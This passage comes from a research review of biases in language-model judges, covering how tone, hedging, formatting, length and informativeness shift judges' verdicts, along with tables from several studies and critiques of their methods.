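A correlation of 0.999 doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts. The same figure would result if a judge picked a winner for other reasons and then rated its style higher. Style is also the vaguest of the five criteria, so it is the easiest to rate from a general impression.

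As a more direct test, the researchers then made one type of change at a time to all the answers from the top-scoring model, a fine-tuned version of the small Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge, did the stylistic rewriting under instructions not to change or remove any factual claim. The researchers added the factual errors by hand, making one important fact wrong in each answer.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
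|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The sarcastic rewrites isolate emotional tone, and with them the model lost nearly all of its score. Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges penalize unconventional style heavily and major factual errors lightly. The table supports a narrower claim, because the changes differ in size. The sarcasm affects the whole answer, whereas the error affects one fact, and GPT-4o mini may have lacked the information to detect it. Most users would also object to an obnoxious assistant. Still, a loss of only 13% when every answer contains an important error is a poor result for a benchmark, whether the judge missed the errors or gave them little weight.

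### Hedges and markers of certainty

Unlike formatting, expressed confidence can indicate whether an answer is correct. If a system hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, "I'm not sure" is evidence of an error, and a judge that can't check the facts may reasonably use it. An experiment on hedging therefore has to add hedges to both correct and incorrect answers.

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) varied the expressed confidence of 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Human annotators had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added either a hedge or a marker of certainty, drawn from the phrases that language models use most often, and annotators corrected any that sounded unnatural. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's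 answer, and decided whether the chatbot was right. Because it had the reference answer, the judge did not need to treat a hedge as a sign of whether the answer was correct.

The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that two of the judges accepted as correct.

| Judge | GPT-4's answers | No marker | Marker of certainty | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 844 correct | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
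| Llama-3-8B | 156 incorrect | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 844 correct | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 156 incorrect | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

Both judges accepted hedged answers less often, whether the answers were correct or not. On GPT-4's answers, hedging lowered the 8B model's acceptance rate by 47 points when the answer was correct and by 40 when it was incorrect. This made the 8B model more accurate on incorrect answers, but most of the answers were correct, so its overall accuracy fell from 87% to 54%. The 70B model's acceptance rate for correct answers fell by only 3 points, and its overall accuracy fell from 91% to 89%. On the Bing chatbot's answers, acceptance fell less, by 26 points for correct answers and 19 for incorrect ones with the 8B model, and by under 2 points with the 70B model.

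The wording of the hedges may partly explain the small model's reaction. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", begin like a refusal, and a weak judge could mistake the whole answer for one.

Markers of certainty did not help either, and they slightly lowered acceptance in most of the tests on these two judges. Some of the inserted phrases are awkward, such as the statement that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds, and a judge could have marked answers down for the wording.

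In a second test, Lee and colleagues had the judges pick the correct answer from a pair, with every combination of hedges, certainty markers and unmarked text. The five judges included GPT-4o, and in both tests most of them favoured unmarked answers, then answers with certainty markers, then hedged answers. The effect was weaker in larger models. Human judges instead based their verdicts on correctness.

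The researchers also added hedges to a stronger model's answers and compared them with a weaker model's. More than 30% of the judges' preferences switched to the weaker model. A developer who trains a system to admit doubt could therefore see its win rate fall even if its answers were just as accurate. The size of the drop with current judges is unknown, because the five judges date from 2024 or earlier and one Llama model's penalty on correct answers was almost sixteen times the other's.

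### Assertive tone and borrowed authority

A text can also sound confident without a phrase such as "I am certain". In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) took pairs of summaries with the same meaning and rewrote one summary in each pair in a more assertive tone, keeping the facts. Five open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters judged the pairs before and after the rewrite. The researchers measured how much the rewritten summary's share of the verdicts rose for each judge.

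The share rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with a plain prompt, depending on the judge, and by 8 to 14 points when the prompt listed four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency). Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns extra credit on criteria such as fluency. Their result fits those of Wu and Aji and of Feuer and colleagues. GPT-4 improved when it gave a separate verdict on each criterion, but naming criteria in a prompt for a single overall verdict does not make the judge weigh them sensibly.

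The rise was at most 2 points under a stricter procedure, in which the judge first quotes evidence for each criterion and then scores the summaries from that evidence alone. With no cues shown, judges using this procedure declared ties on 82 to 94% of near-equivalent pairs, compared with almost none under the plain prompt. A tie is the right verdict on such pairs, but this result doesn't show how well the procedure picks the better summary when there is one.

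The measure counts movement towards the assertive summary but records movement away from it as zero, so a judge that penalised assertiveness would appear unbiased. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Because the facts in each pair were the same, the experiment also can't show whether assertiveness helps a false answer more than a true one.

Lee and colleagues found that certainty markers slightly hurt an answer, while Tapwal and colleagues found that an assertive tone helped. These results are compatible because the studies used different edits and tasks. An assertive rewrite removes qualifications and weak verbs throughout a text, whereas a certainty marker adds a phrase that a reader may find odd. Lee's judges could also check answers against a reference, while Tapwal's chose between two summaries of equal merit.

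An invented citation would make an answer seem more authoritative without supporting it. Tapwal and colleagues tested a related cue by attaching a credible but meaningless badge to a summary. Under the plain prompt, almost all of the change in verdicts from Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr went in the direction of the badge, but this proportion doesn't show how many verdicts changed. Judges might also respond differently to a false reference inside an answer than to a badge next to it.

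### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

All of these experiments start with a researcher who suspects a particular bias. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for others. BiasScope begins with seven known biases and uses pairs in which one answer is better than the other:

1. A larger "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer to exploit a known bias, for example by making it longer, while trying to keep its conclusion the same.
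2. The judge picks an answer and explains its choice. If it picks the worse one, it has to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher model reads these explanations, names the bias behind each mistake and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set, JudgeBench, to exploit each proposed bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

The process repeats up to four times. Lai and colleagues ran it on seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the resulting lists ranged from 14 biases (for Qwen3-8B) to 48 (for Qwen2.5-1.5B). On average, exploiting a listed bias raised the error rate by 6.9 points. The listed biases include preferences for novel information, answers that repeat the source text exactly and content attributed to an authority.

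The number of biases is inflated because any rise in the error rate counts, however small. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" was counted because it raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three of the 620 pairs. The error rate on the unaltered pairs varied by as much between rounds. Several of the biases also overlap, such as "educational value bias" and "educational bias".

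Length bias may also explain some of the rise in errors. In a separate check on two judges, the rewritten answers were about 30% longer than the originals. The error rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 24.9% to 46.4% with the rewrites, but only to 27.9% when the researchers cut the rewrites to the original length. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 34.7% to 54.7% with the full rewrites and to 36.1% with the shortened ones. Lai and colleagues emphasize that some of the rise remained after the cut, which rules out length as the only cause, but most of it disappeared. Cutting an answer can also remove the passage that misled the judge, so the check can't show how much of the effect was due to length.

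Lai and colleagues also used BiasScope to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original JudgeBench to 74.7% on the new test, and the best of five judges, Doubao-Seed-1.6, went from 11.9% to 20.4%. The researchers generated 6,200 altered pairs and kept only those that another model, Qwen3-32B, had judged wrongly with the answers in both orders, before a final check by hand. Because of this filtering, the error rates don't show how often biases mislead judges in ordinary use. The test is more useful for comparing judges, and GPT-4o's error rate was 54 percentage points higher than Doubao's.

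### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The effects of two changes are comparable when the same judge was tested on both, with similar material and the same measure. Soumik's data allow this comparison for formatting and length. Formatting had the larger effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Gemini models, whose scores for markdown were 0.36 to 0.80 higher than their scores for added length. Soumik states that formatting had the larger effect on every model, but Llama's score was slightly lower for markdown (+0.40) than for length (+0.44). The length scores are also less reliable, because some of the "expansions" were shorter than the originals.

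Qwen3-8B showed the opposite order in Lai and colleagues' tests. Rewriting the wrong answers to exploit length bias raised its error rate by 6.8 points, while exploiting formatting bias raised it by 3.9. The teacher model decided how much to change in each case, so the difference may come from the extent of the rewrites.

Tapwal and colleagues used the same measure for assertive tone and redundant text. With the plain prompt, each raised the altered summary's share of verdicts by 4 to 11 points, so neither had a clearly stronger effect.

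Comparisons between studies need more care because the scales differ. Soumik's +0.76 for markdown is about seven times Tapwal's largest shift for assertive tone, 0.11, partly because the two are measured differently. If a judge at first splits its verdicts evenly and then moves 11 points towards the assertive summary, it chooses that summary 61% of the time and the other 39%, which is +0.22 on Soumik's scale. The remaining gap could reflect the difference between formatting and tone, or between Gemini 2.5 Pro and a judge with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

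## Judges compared with human raters and answer keys on unaltered answers

Researchers can also test for length bias without changing any answers. They take pairs of model-written answers, use human raters or an answer key to identify the better one in each pair, and check whether the judge makes more mistakes when the better answer is shorter. Padding experiments control the content more tightly, but this design uses the kind of text that judges handle in practice.

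A judge's preference for longer answers can't be called a bias without human ratings or an answer key to compare it with. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of model judges on medical questions, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, even with controls for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Those controls don't rule out that the longer answers were better.

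### Accuracy parity

Saito and colleagues adapted their measure of agreement with human raters from fairness research, where accuracy parity means that a system is equally accurate for two groups of people. Their two groups were pairs of answers where the human chose the longer one and pairs where the human chose the shorter one.

Number the two answers in a pair 0 and 1. Let *Y* be the human's choice, *Y′* the judge's choice and *S* the longer answer. The bias score is

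P(*Y′* ≠ *Y* | *S* ≠ *Y*) − P(*Y′* ≠ *Y* | *S* = *Y*).

The score is the judge's error rate when the human chose the shorter answer minus its error rate when the human chose the longer one. Suppose a human chose the longer answer in 120 pairs and the shorter one in 80. If the judge disagrees on 18 of the 120 (15%) and 36 of the 80 (45%), its score is 0.45 − 0.15 = +0.30. An unbiased judge scores zero, and a negative score means the judge favours shorter answers.

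The measure doesn't require a judge to pick long and short answers equally often. Saito and colleagues rejected that requirement because a fair judge may take length into account, unlike race or gender.

A 2023 study applied the measure to HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between pairs of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 0.428. GPT-4 had done well on the repetitive-list test, so a judge that handles crude padding well can still favor longer answers too often on ordinary text.

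Saito and colleagues warn that the score does not account for the size of the length difference. A judge might agree with people 90% of the time when the lengths differ greatly and 60% when they are nearly equal, regardless of whether people prefer the longer or the shorter answer. Its score would be zero, although the length difference clearly affects its agreement with people. They recommend reporting the score with a plot of agreement against length difference.

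Mistakes in the human labels can also raise the score. Suppose the longer answer is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs and the raters choose wrongly 10% of the time. They will pick the shorter answer in 420 pairs, wrongly in 60 of them (14%), and the longer answer in 580, wrongly in 40 (7%). A perfect judge would therefore score +0.07. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so nobody can tell how much of GPT-4's 0.328 comes from such mistakes.

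### Twelve judges in seven languages

Mikhailov and colleagues found an average gap between judges and humans in PRIMEAPE, but the gap varies widely between judges and languages. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers, and annotators chose an answer or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The twelve judges date from 2024 and 2025. For seven of them, the table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the longer answer than the annotators did.

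| Judge | All seven languages | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +14.5 | +16.7 | +7.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | +9.9 | +10.8 | +13.2 | +3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +9.4 | +11.0 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | −4.4 | +12.4 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +4.8 | +8.3 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | +5.0 | +3.8 | −11.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −11.5 |

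Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini are the only two of the twelve judges with a negative average, but this doesn't mean they prefer short answers. In Hindi, the annotators chose the longer answer 77% of the time. A judge that picked at random would choose it 50% of the time and score −27. Both small models behave partly like a random judge. Qwen2.5-7B picked whichever answer came first, in both orders, in 45.7% of comparisons, and each of these counts as half a choice for the longer answer. Phi-4-mini gave a readable verdict in both orders only 54.6% of the time. In English, where the annotators chose the longer answer 54% of the time, neither model's score is negative.

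GPT-5 favoured longer answers less than the annotators did in English and much more than they did in Spanish. The language may not be the cause, because older models wrote the English answers and the Spanish part has only 86 pairs.

In PRIMEAPE, the gap between judges and humans also depended on how much the answers differed in length. For overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer 0.2 percentage points less often than humans did when the lengths differed by under 25%, but 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. The average gap also varied by criterion: it was 6.5 points for naturalness and 1.4 for relevance.

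Other studies have found differences in the same direction. On spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for humans. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which uses questions about software code, model judges scored answers lower than people did at every length, but the gap fell from 4.85 points for answers under 100 words to 1.16 points for answers of 100 to 300 words. Length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap, and the judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.92 or higher in every length group.

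### Pairs that people scored as equal

When people rate two answers as equal, a judge with no preference for length should pick the longer one about as often as the shorter one. In PRIMEAPE, when the annotators declared a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

The judges also declared far fewer ties than the annotators, which by itself can widen the differences in the table. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 30 times, choose the shorter one 10 times and declare a tie 60 times. If a tie counts as half a choice for each answer, their rate of choosing the longer answer is 60%. A judge that has the same three-to-one preference but never declares a tie would have a rate of 75%.

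Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, looked for the same bias in models that judge recordings. They turned text conversations from Chatbot Arena into speech and selected pairs of answers that people had rated as ties but whose transcripts differed in length by at least five tokens (words or parts of words). All the audio models they tested chose the longer answer significantly more often than the shorter one.

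The bias had little effect on the ranking of the systems that produced the answers. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. Manakul and colleagues say this is because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias did not favour particular systems.

The second reason won't hold on every leaderboard. Suppose two systems each win 40 of 100 comparisons and tie in the other 20, and the judge awards 70% of the ties to the longer answer. Both finish with 50 wins if each writes the longer answer half the time, but if one system always does, it wins 54 to 46. A correlation of 0.90 on one set of systems therefore doesn't show that a biased judge will rank another set correctly.

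### Length and informativeness

A judge that picks longer answers may be responding to the extra detail in them. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* separates length from informativeness for judges that compare answers to questions about images. It defines informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. In one pair, the question asks for a park's name, but the image doesn't show the name. One answer says so, while the other invents a name. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model correctly said that it couldn't tell when the researchers asked it the question directly.

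The researchers had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They defined informativeness bias as

accuracy when the human-preferred answer is the more informative one − accuracy when it is the less informative one.

This measure has the same form as accuracy parity, with informativeness in place of length. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one, a bias of 59.0 points. Its length bias on the same data was 32.9 points. Harder pairs in the second group could lower accuracy, but only to about 50%, the result of guessing. An accuracy of 26.3% therefore means that something about the more informative answers led the judge to choose them.

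An ordinary accuracy score hides much of this because people prefer the less informative answer in only 32% of the benchmark's pairs. GPT-4o's overall accuracy is 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3, or about 66%. With equal groups, it would be about 56%. When the researchers balanced the data this way, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. They consider the balanced figure closer to the judges' real performance, but whether it is depends on how often the less informative answer is better in actual use.

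The researchers then kept only pairs of nearly equal length. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and between 26 and 46 points of bias remained across four judges and two benchmarks. This supports the conclusion that the two biases overlap and that judges favour the more informative answer even when it isn't longer. That is weaker than the researchers' claim that informativeness is the root cause of length bias. The labels may also reflect GPT-4o's own criteria for informativeness, which could inflate its measured bias. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 Vision also had biases of 41 and 53 points on the same benchmark.

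### Short correct answers against long wrong ones

An answer key removes the uncertainty about human preferences. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-JudgeBench, which is built from image questions with known answers. One test pairs a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with a long chain of reasoning that reaches a wrong answer.

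Of the 20 judges, 17 chose the correct answer less than 10% of the time. GPT-5 in thinking mode chose it 21% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 23%, and LLaVA-v1.6 36%. LLaVA-v1.6 is a small, older model whose accuracy was close to chance on most of the other tests, so it probably did best here because it was guessing more.

The choice of questions may explain these scores, which otherwise look like overwhelming length bias. None of the answer-writing models had produced a correct chain of reasoning for any of the questions used. A judge that also can't solve a question may reach the same wrong answer and prefer the response that agrees with it. The bare answer also gives the judge no reasoning to check.

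M-JudgeBench has a fairer test in which both answers include reasoning, one short and one long. The short answer is correct in half of the pairs and the long one in the other half. The table shows how often six of the judges chose the correct answer in these pairs, and in pairs where both answers were short or both were long and came from the same model. The last column gives the difference between the previous two.

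| Judge | Both short | Both long | Correct short, wrong long | Correct long, wrong short | Length bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.1% | 54.6% | 33.5% | 79.4% | +46 |
| GLM-4.5V, thinking mode | 61.4% | 51.3% | 34.2% | 70.2% | +36 |
| GPT-5, chat version | 61.0% | 56.7% | 42.2% | 76.9% | +35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6% | 70.0% | 61.2% | 74.5% | +13 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 59.1% | 60.6% | 52.6% | −8 |
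| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.6% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 40.3% | −37 |

The judges differ in the size and direction of their bias. The percentages imply about 325 pairs in each direction, so the margin of error for GPT-4o's difference is roughly 8 points. Its slight preference for short answers is therefore only borderline statistically significant, while the large biases of GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B are clear.

GPT-4o's result also conflicts with its length bias of +32.9 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge. That benchmark counts human preferences as correct, and the extra length in its answers is often added description. M-JudgeBench uses an answer key, and the extra length consists of reasoning steps. A length bias measured for GPT-4o on one kind of answer may not apply to another.

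### Preferring long answers and misreading them

A judge can make mistakes on long answers because it prefers length or because it reads long texts badly. If it prefers length, it does well when the longer answer is right and badly when the shorter one is, but the preference shouldn't make it less accurate when both answers are long. If it reads long texts badly, its accuracy falls towards 50% when both are long.

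GPT-4.1 fits the first pattern. It was almost as accurate on two long answers (54.6%) as on two short ones (56.1%), yet its accuracy differed by 46 points when only one answer was long. GLM-4.5V in thinking mode seems to have both problems. Its accuracy fell to 51.3% when both answers were long. On pairs written by two different models, it fell from 78% for short answers to 52% for long ones. The short and long pairs may cover different questions, so harder material could explain some of the drop.

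The answers in most benchmarks are too short to show whether judges have trouble with long texts. Answers average 194 tokens in MT-Bench and 446 in JudgeBench. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected six datasets of documents that average about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing, and compared judges' verdicts with those of experts. The best combination of judge and instructions, Qwen3-Max with reference material, was right 67% of the time.

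The researchers divided each dataset into four equal groups by length and measured the accuracy of Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 in each group. The judges had no reference material or rubrics.

| Dataset | Accuracy as the documents get longer |
|---|---|
| Research reports (RealDeepResearch) | Generally falls |
| Scientific surveys | Generally falls |
| Long reasoning with a checkable answer | Generally falls |
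| Research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | Highest in the second-shortest group |
| Creative writing | Doesn't fall, and rises for some judges |
| Medical reviews | No clear pattern |

Length therefore has no consistent effect on accuracy, and even two sets of research reports gave different results. Where accuracy falls with length, the reason may be that the longer documents cover harder topics or differ less in quality. The researchers also counted a judge's failure to process a document as an error, which could lower accuracy on the longest documents. These failures were most common when the prompt included references and rubrics, so they probably matter less here.

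These results show how well judges handle long material, but not whether they prefer it. For pairs, the researchers used the average length of the two documents, which doesn't show whether judges chose the longer one.

A judge that overlooks faults in a long document will score it too highly, and so will a judge that favors length. In one of the study's cases, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field when the orientation of a molecule is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens but addressed the uncertain orientation in only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The judge may have missed the gap or given credit for the coverage, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

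### What else differs between unaltered answers

The main weakness of this design is that unaltered answers differ in more than length. Mikhailov and colleagues say their results don't isolate the effect of verbosity because length and content vary together. The judges favor answers at least twice as long as the alternative more strongly than people do, but this could be because they give more credit for extra facts, examples or structure. Equalizing the lengths doesn't solve this, since the answers still differ in content.

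A judge may also favour longer answers because of which model wrote them. In PRIMEAPE's six languages other than English, GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers on average. As a judge, it also favoured its own answers by 10 points more than people did, after the researchers subtracted the same excess for a group of unrelated judges. Its preference for long answers might therefore come from a preference for its own, or the reverse. In English, GPT-4o-mini wrote none of the answers but still chose the longer one 14.5 points more often than people did. A preference for its own writing can't explain that, though a dislike of the style of GPT-4, which wrote the shortest English answers, might explain part of it.

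A regression can control for authorship, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* did with its medical answers, but controlling for content as well would require annotators to mark how the answers differ. Without those annotations, researchers can show that a judge disagrees with human raters or an answer key more often when the better answer is short, but not how much of the disagreement is due to length.

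## Why judges favour longer answers

Judges may favour longer answers for three main reasons. Longer answers often contain more information, which judges may be rewarding. Judges may also have learned the preference from training data in which the chosen answer was usually the longer one. Or they may use length as a substitute for correctness when they can't tell whether an answer is right.

All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If judges reward only information, padding shouldn't help an answer. If they learned the preference, it should change with the training data. If they use length as a substitute for checking, the preference should be weaker on questions they can answer easily.

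### Length as a sign of information

Hu and colleagues divide the quality a judge perceives in an answer into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which usually grows with it. They define desirability as the probability that the judge would accept the answer, and measure information mass as entropy, which rises as a text becomes more varied.

They tested both parts on AlpacaEval's instructions, using GPT-4 to write and judge the answers. To vary desirability, they told GPT-4 to write biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or verbose answers, and tried to keep the entropy the same as in its ordinary answers. All five types won well under 50% of comparisons with the ordinary answers. The verbose answers were long and full of broad, unrelated details, so their losses show that GPT-4 didn't reward length when the extra text was irrelevant.

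The researchers varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, without giving instructions about correctness or tone. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons with ordinary answers, and the detailed answers won 65.8%. The researchers also had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges and compared these with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
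|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The win rate rises with entropy up to about 700 words, then falls while entropy keeps rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers are less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. But they infer the lower desirability from the lower win rate instead of measuring it separately. That makes the theory hard to disprove, because it can explain a long answer's win by its information mass and a loss by its low desirability.

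Entropy also doesn't measure usefulness. In the boiling-point example, a sentence about the history of thermometers could raise the entropy as much as the one about mountains, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to boil water. The table shows that GPT-4 favoured longer and more varied answers up to a point, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was rewarding useful information.

Padding experiments are a better test because they try to add length without information. If judges favour longer answers for the information in them, padding should have little effect, and Soumik found an effect close to zero for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, clearly favoured the longer answers. Information can explain their preference only if the padding added new facts despite instructions not to.

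### When a preference for information is a bias

Many readers also want more information, so a judge may be right to reward it. Hu and colleagues asked 25 people who work with language models to compare the same GPT-4 answers. The table shows how often each type of answer beat an ordinary one.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | GPT-4 as judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| Be detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% |
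| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% |

People liked detailed answers almost as much as GPT-4 did, and they disliked concise ones even more than GPT-4 did. Most of GPT-4's preference for information was therefore not a bias when judged against human preference.

The preference for longer answers becomes a bias when the user doesn't need the extra information. In one of the study's examples, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one.

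People also seem to dislike length that adds little information. In the padding experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, while the four reward models preferred it in 60.1%. The reward models were therefore biased towards length relative to people.

The human votes are reliable only as an average. After the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, 89 of the 100 pairs remained, and 33.7% of 89 is 30 pairs. That is too few to be explained by chance variation around an even split. But the published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs, when choosing between the two answers at random would produce about 22 unanimous pairs. Raters could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity less likely, but agreement was still poor. A reward model that disagreed with the majority on one of these pairs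 therefore wasn't necessarily wrong.

### Preferences learned from training data

Hu and colleagues trace length bias to the way developers train chatbots. People compare answers and often choose the more detailed one. A reward model learns from these choices to score longer answers higher, and a chatbot trained to get high scores learns the same preference. When that chatbot later judges other models' answers, it may favour the longer ones.

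In 14 widely used preference datasets, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. Ten reward models all scored GPT-4's detailed answers above its ordinary ones, and its ordinary answers above its concise ones.

Neither finding shows that the reward models inherited a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. Some of the preference for length may also have come from models rather than people, since one dataset uses GPT-4's answers as the preferred ones and a reward model labelled another.

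Training can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and a reward model can detect no difference between the answers except length. Trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, the model learns to score the longer answer 0.41 higher in every pair. A developer who uses it to pick the better answer will therefore get the longer one every time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of such preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data of their four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. In their own experiment, the reward models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people preferred it 20.9% of the time. The reward models' preferences were therefore closer to their training labels than to the preferences of people in the experiment. This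 comparison is rough because answers with jargon in the training data also differ from their rivals in other ways.

The evidence for length is weaker. The correlation between extra length and human choice was about the same in the training sample as in the experiment, where most people chose the shorter version, so these labels are not an obvious source of the reward models' preference for length. It could have come from earlier training of the language models underlying the reward models.

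The researchers also tested whether new data could reduce the preference:

1. They took pairs of answers from the training data.
2. GPT-4o lengthened the rejected answer in each pair.
3. They added 1,000 new pairs in which the original chosen answer was still the better one.
4. They trained the reward models further on these pairs.

After retraining, the reward models chose the longer version about 15 percentage points less often, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 29.7 points. Their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0. The retraining reduced the preference for length but may not have improved the verdicts on individual pairs.

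This experiment shows that training data can change a preference for length, but not that the original preference came from human labels, because the same retraining might weaken a preference with a different origin. A more direct test would have one language model judge the same answers before and after its preference training.

### Length as a substitute for checking

A judge that can't solve a question may favour the answer that looks more thorough. This may be why most judges in M-JudgeBench preferred long wrong answers to bare correct ones. Alternatively, the judges may have made the same mistakes as the models that wrote the wrong answers.

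Giving the judge a reference solution should reduce its preference for longer answers. GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong maths answers when Zheng and colleagues gave it a reference solution, but their test didn't vary length. The ideal experiment would have a judge compare padded and unpadded versions of the same answers, with and without a reference solution, to see whether the preference for length shrinks.

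Difficulty offers an indirect test of why judges favour longer answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had judges score answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks from 1 to 10. A model then made each answer slightly longer or shorter while trying to keep its meaning. One 28-word explanation of why a man lying on moss must be in a forest grew to 44 words in the longer version ("Looking carefully at the passage, we can see that…") and shrank to 19 in the shorter one.

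Llama-3.1-8B, the main judge in the study, gave the original answers an average score of 5.84, the longer versions 6.00 and the shorter versions 5.24. Shortening the answers lowered the average score nearly four times as much as lengthening them raised it. An experiment that only lengthens answers would therefore miss most of this judge's preference for length.

To check whether shortening had made the answers worse, Xu and colleagues had graduate students compare 250 altered answers with the originals. Three students rated each pair from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equal. The average ratings were 3.01 for factual consistency, 2.98 for logical coherence, 2.96 for completeness and 2.94 for overall quality. The students rated the altered answer as worse in overall quality only 6.3% of the time.

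These averages combine all 250 pairs, so if the sample included both longer and shorter versions, a mild preference for one could cancel out a mild dislike of the other. But even if half the pairs were shortened and every low rating fell on them, the students would have rated shortened answers as worse only about one time in eight. They therefore found little wrong with most of the shortened answers, which supports calling the judge's penalty a bias.

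The penalty varied by benchmark. Each figure in the table is an average over 500 questions, and Xu and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from differences smaller than 0.15.

| Benchmark | Change for longer answers | Change for shorter answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | +0.04 | −0.39 |
| SocialMaze (social reasoning) | +0.07 | −0.43 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | +0.21 | −0.78 |
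| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +0.32 | −0.82 |

The contrast between school maths and graduate science fits the idea that judges rely on length when they can't check an answer. The CommonsenseQA result doesn't fit, because the penalty for short answers was almost as large as on GPQA even though the questions are about everyday knowledge. The type of question seems to matter, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

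Asking for reasoning before the score made little difference. When the prompt demanded strict scoring, the negative versions lowered GPT-4.1's scores by an average of 0.36 points without reasoning and 0.35 with it, across the seven biases in the study. With an ordinary prompt, the drops were 0.75 without reasoning and 0.86 with it. The effect of length alone could still differ from these averages.

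The printed prompt templates have a place for the answer but none for the question, although the method description says the judge receives both. If the templates are complete, the judges had little chance to check correctness, and reasoning before scoring couldn't have helped much. The scores would then reflect how judges rate the appearance of an answer more than how they use length when they can check correctness.

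### Inside a judge's activations

Xu and colleagues also looked for length bias inside three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the activations for original and altered answers to see whether each bias changed them consistently.

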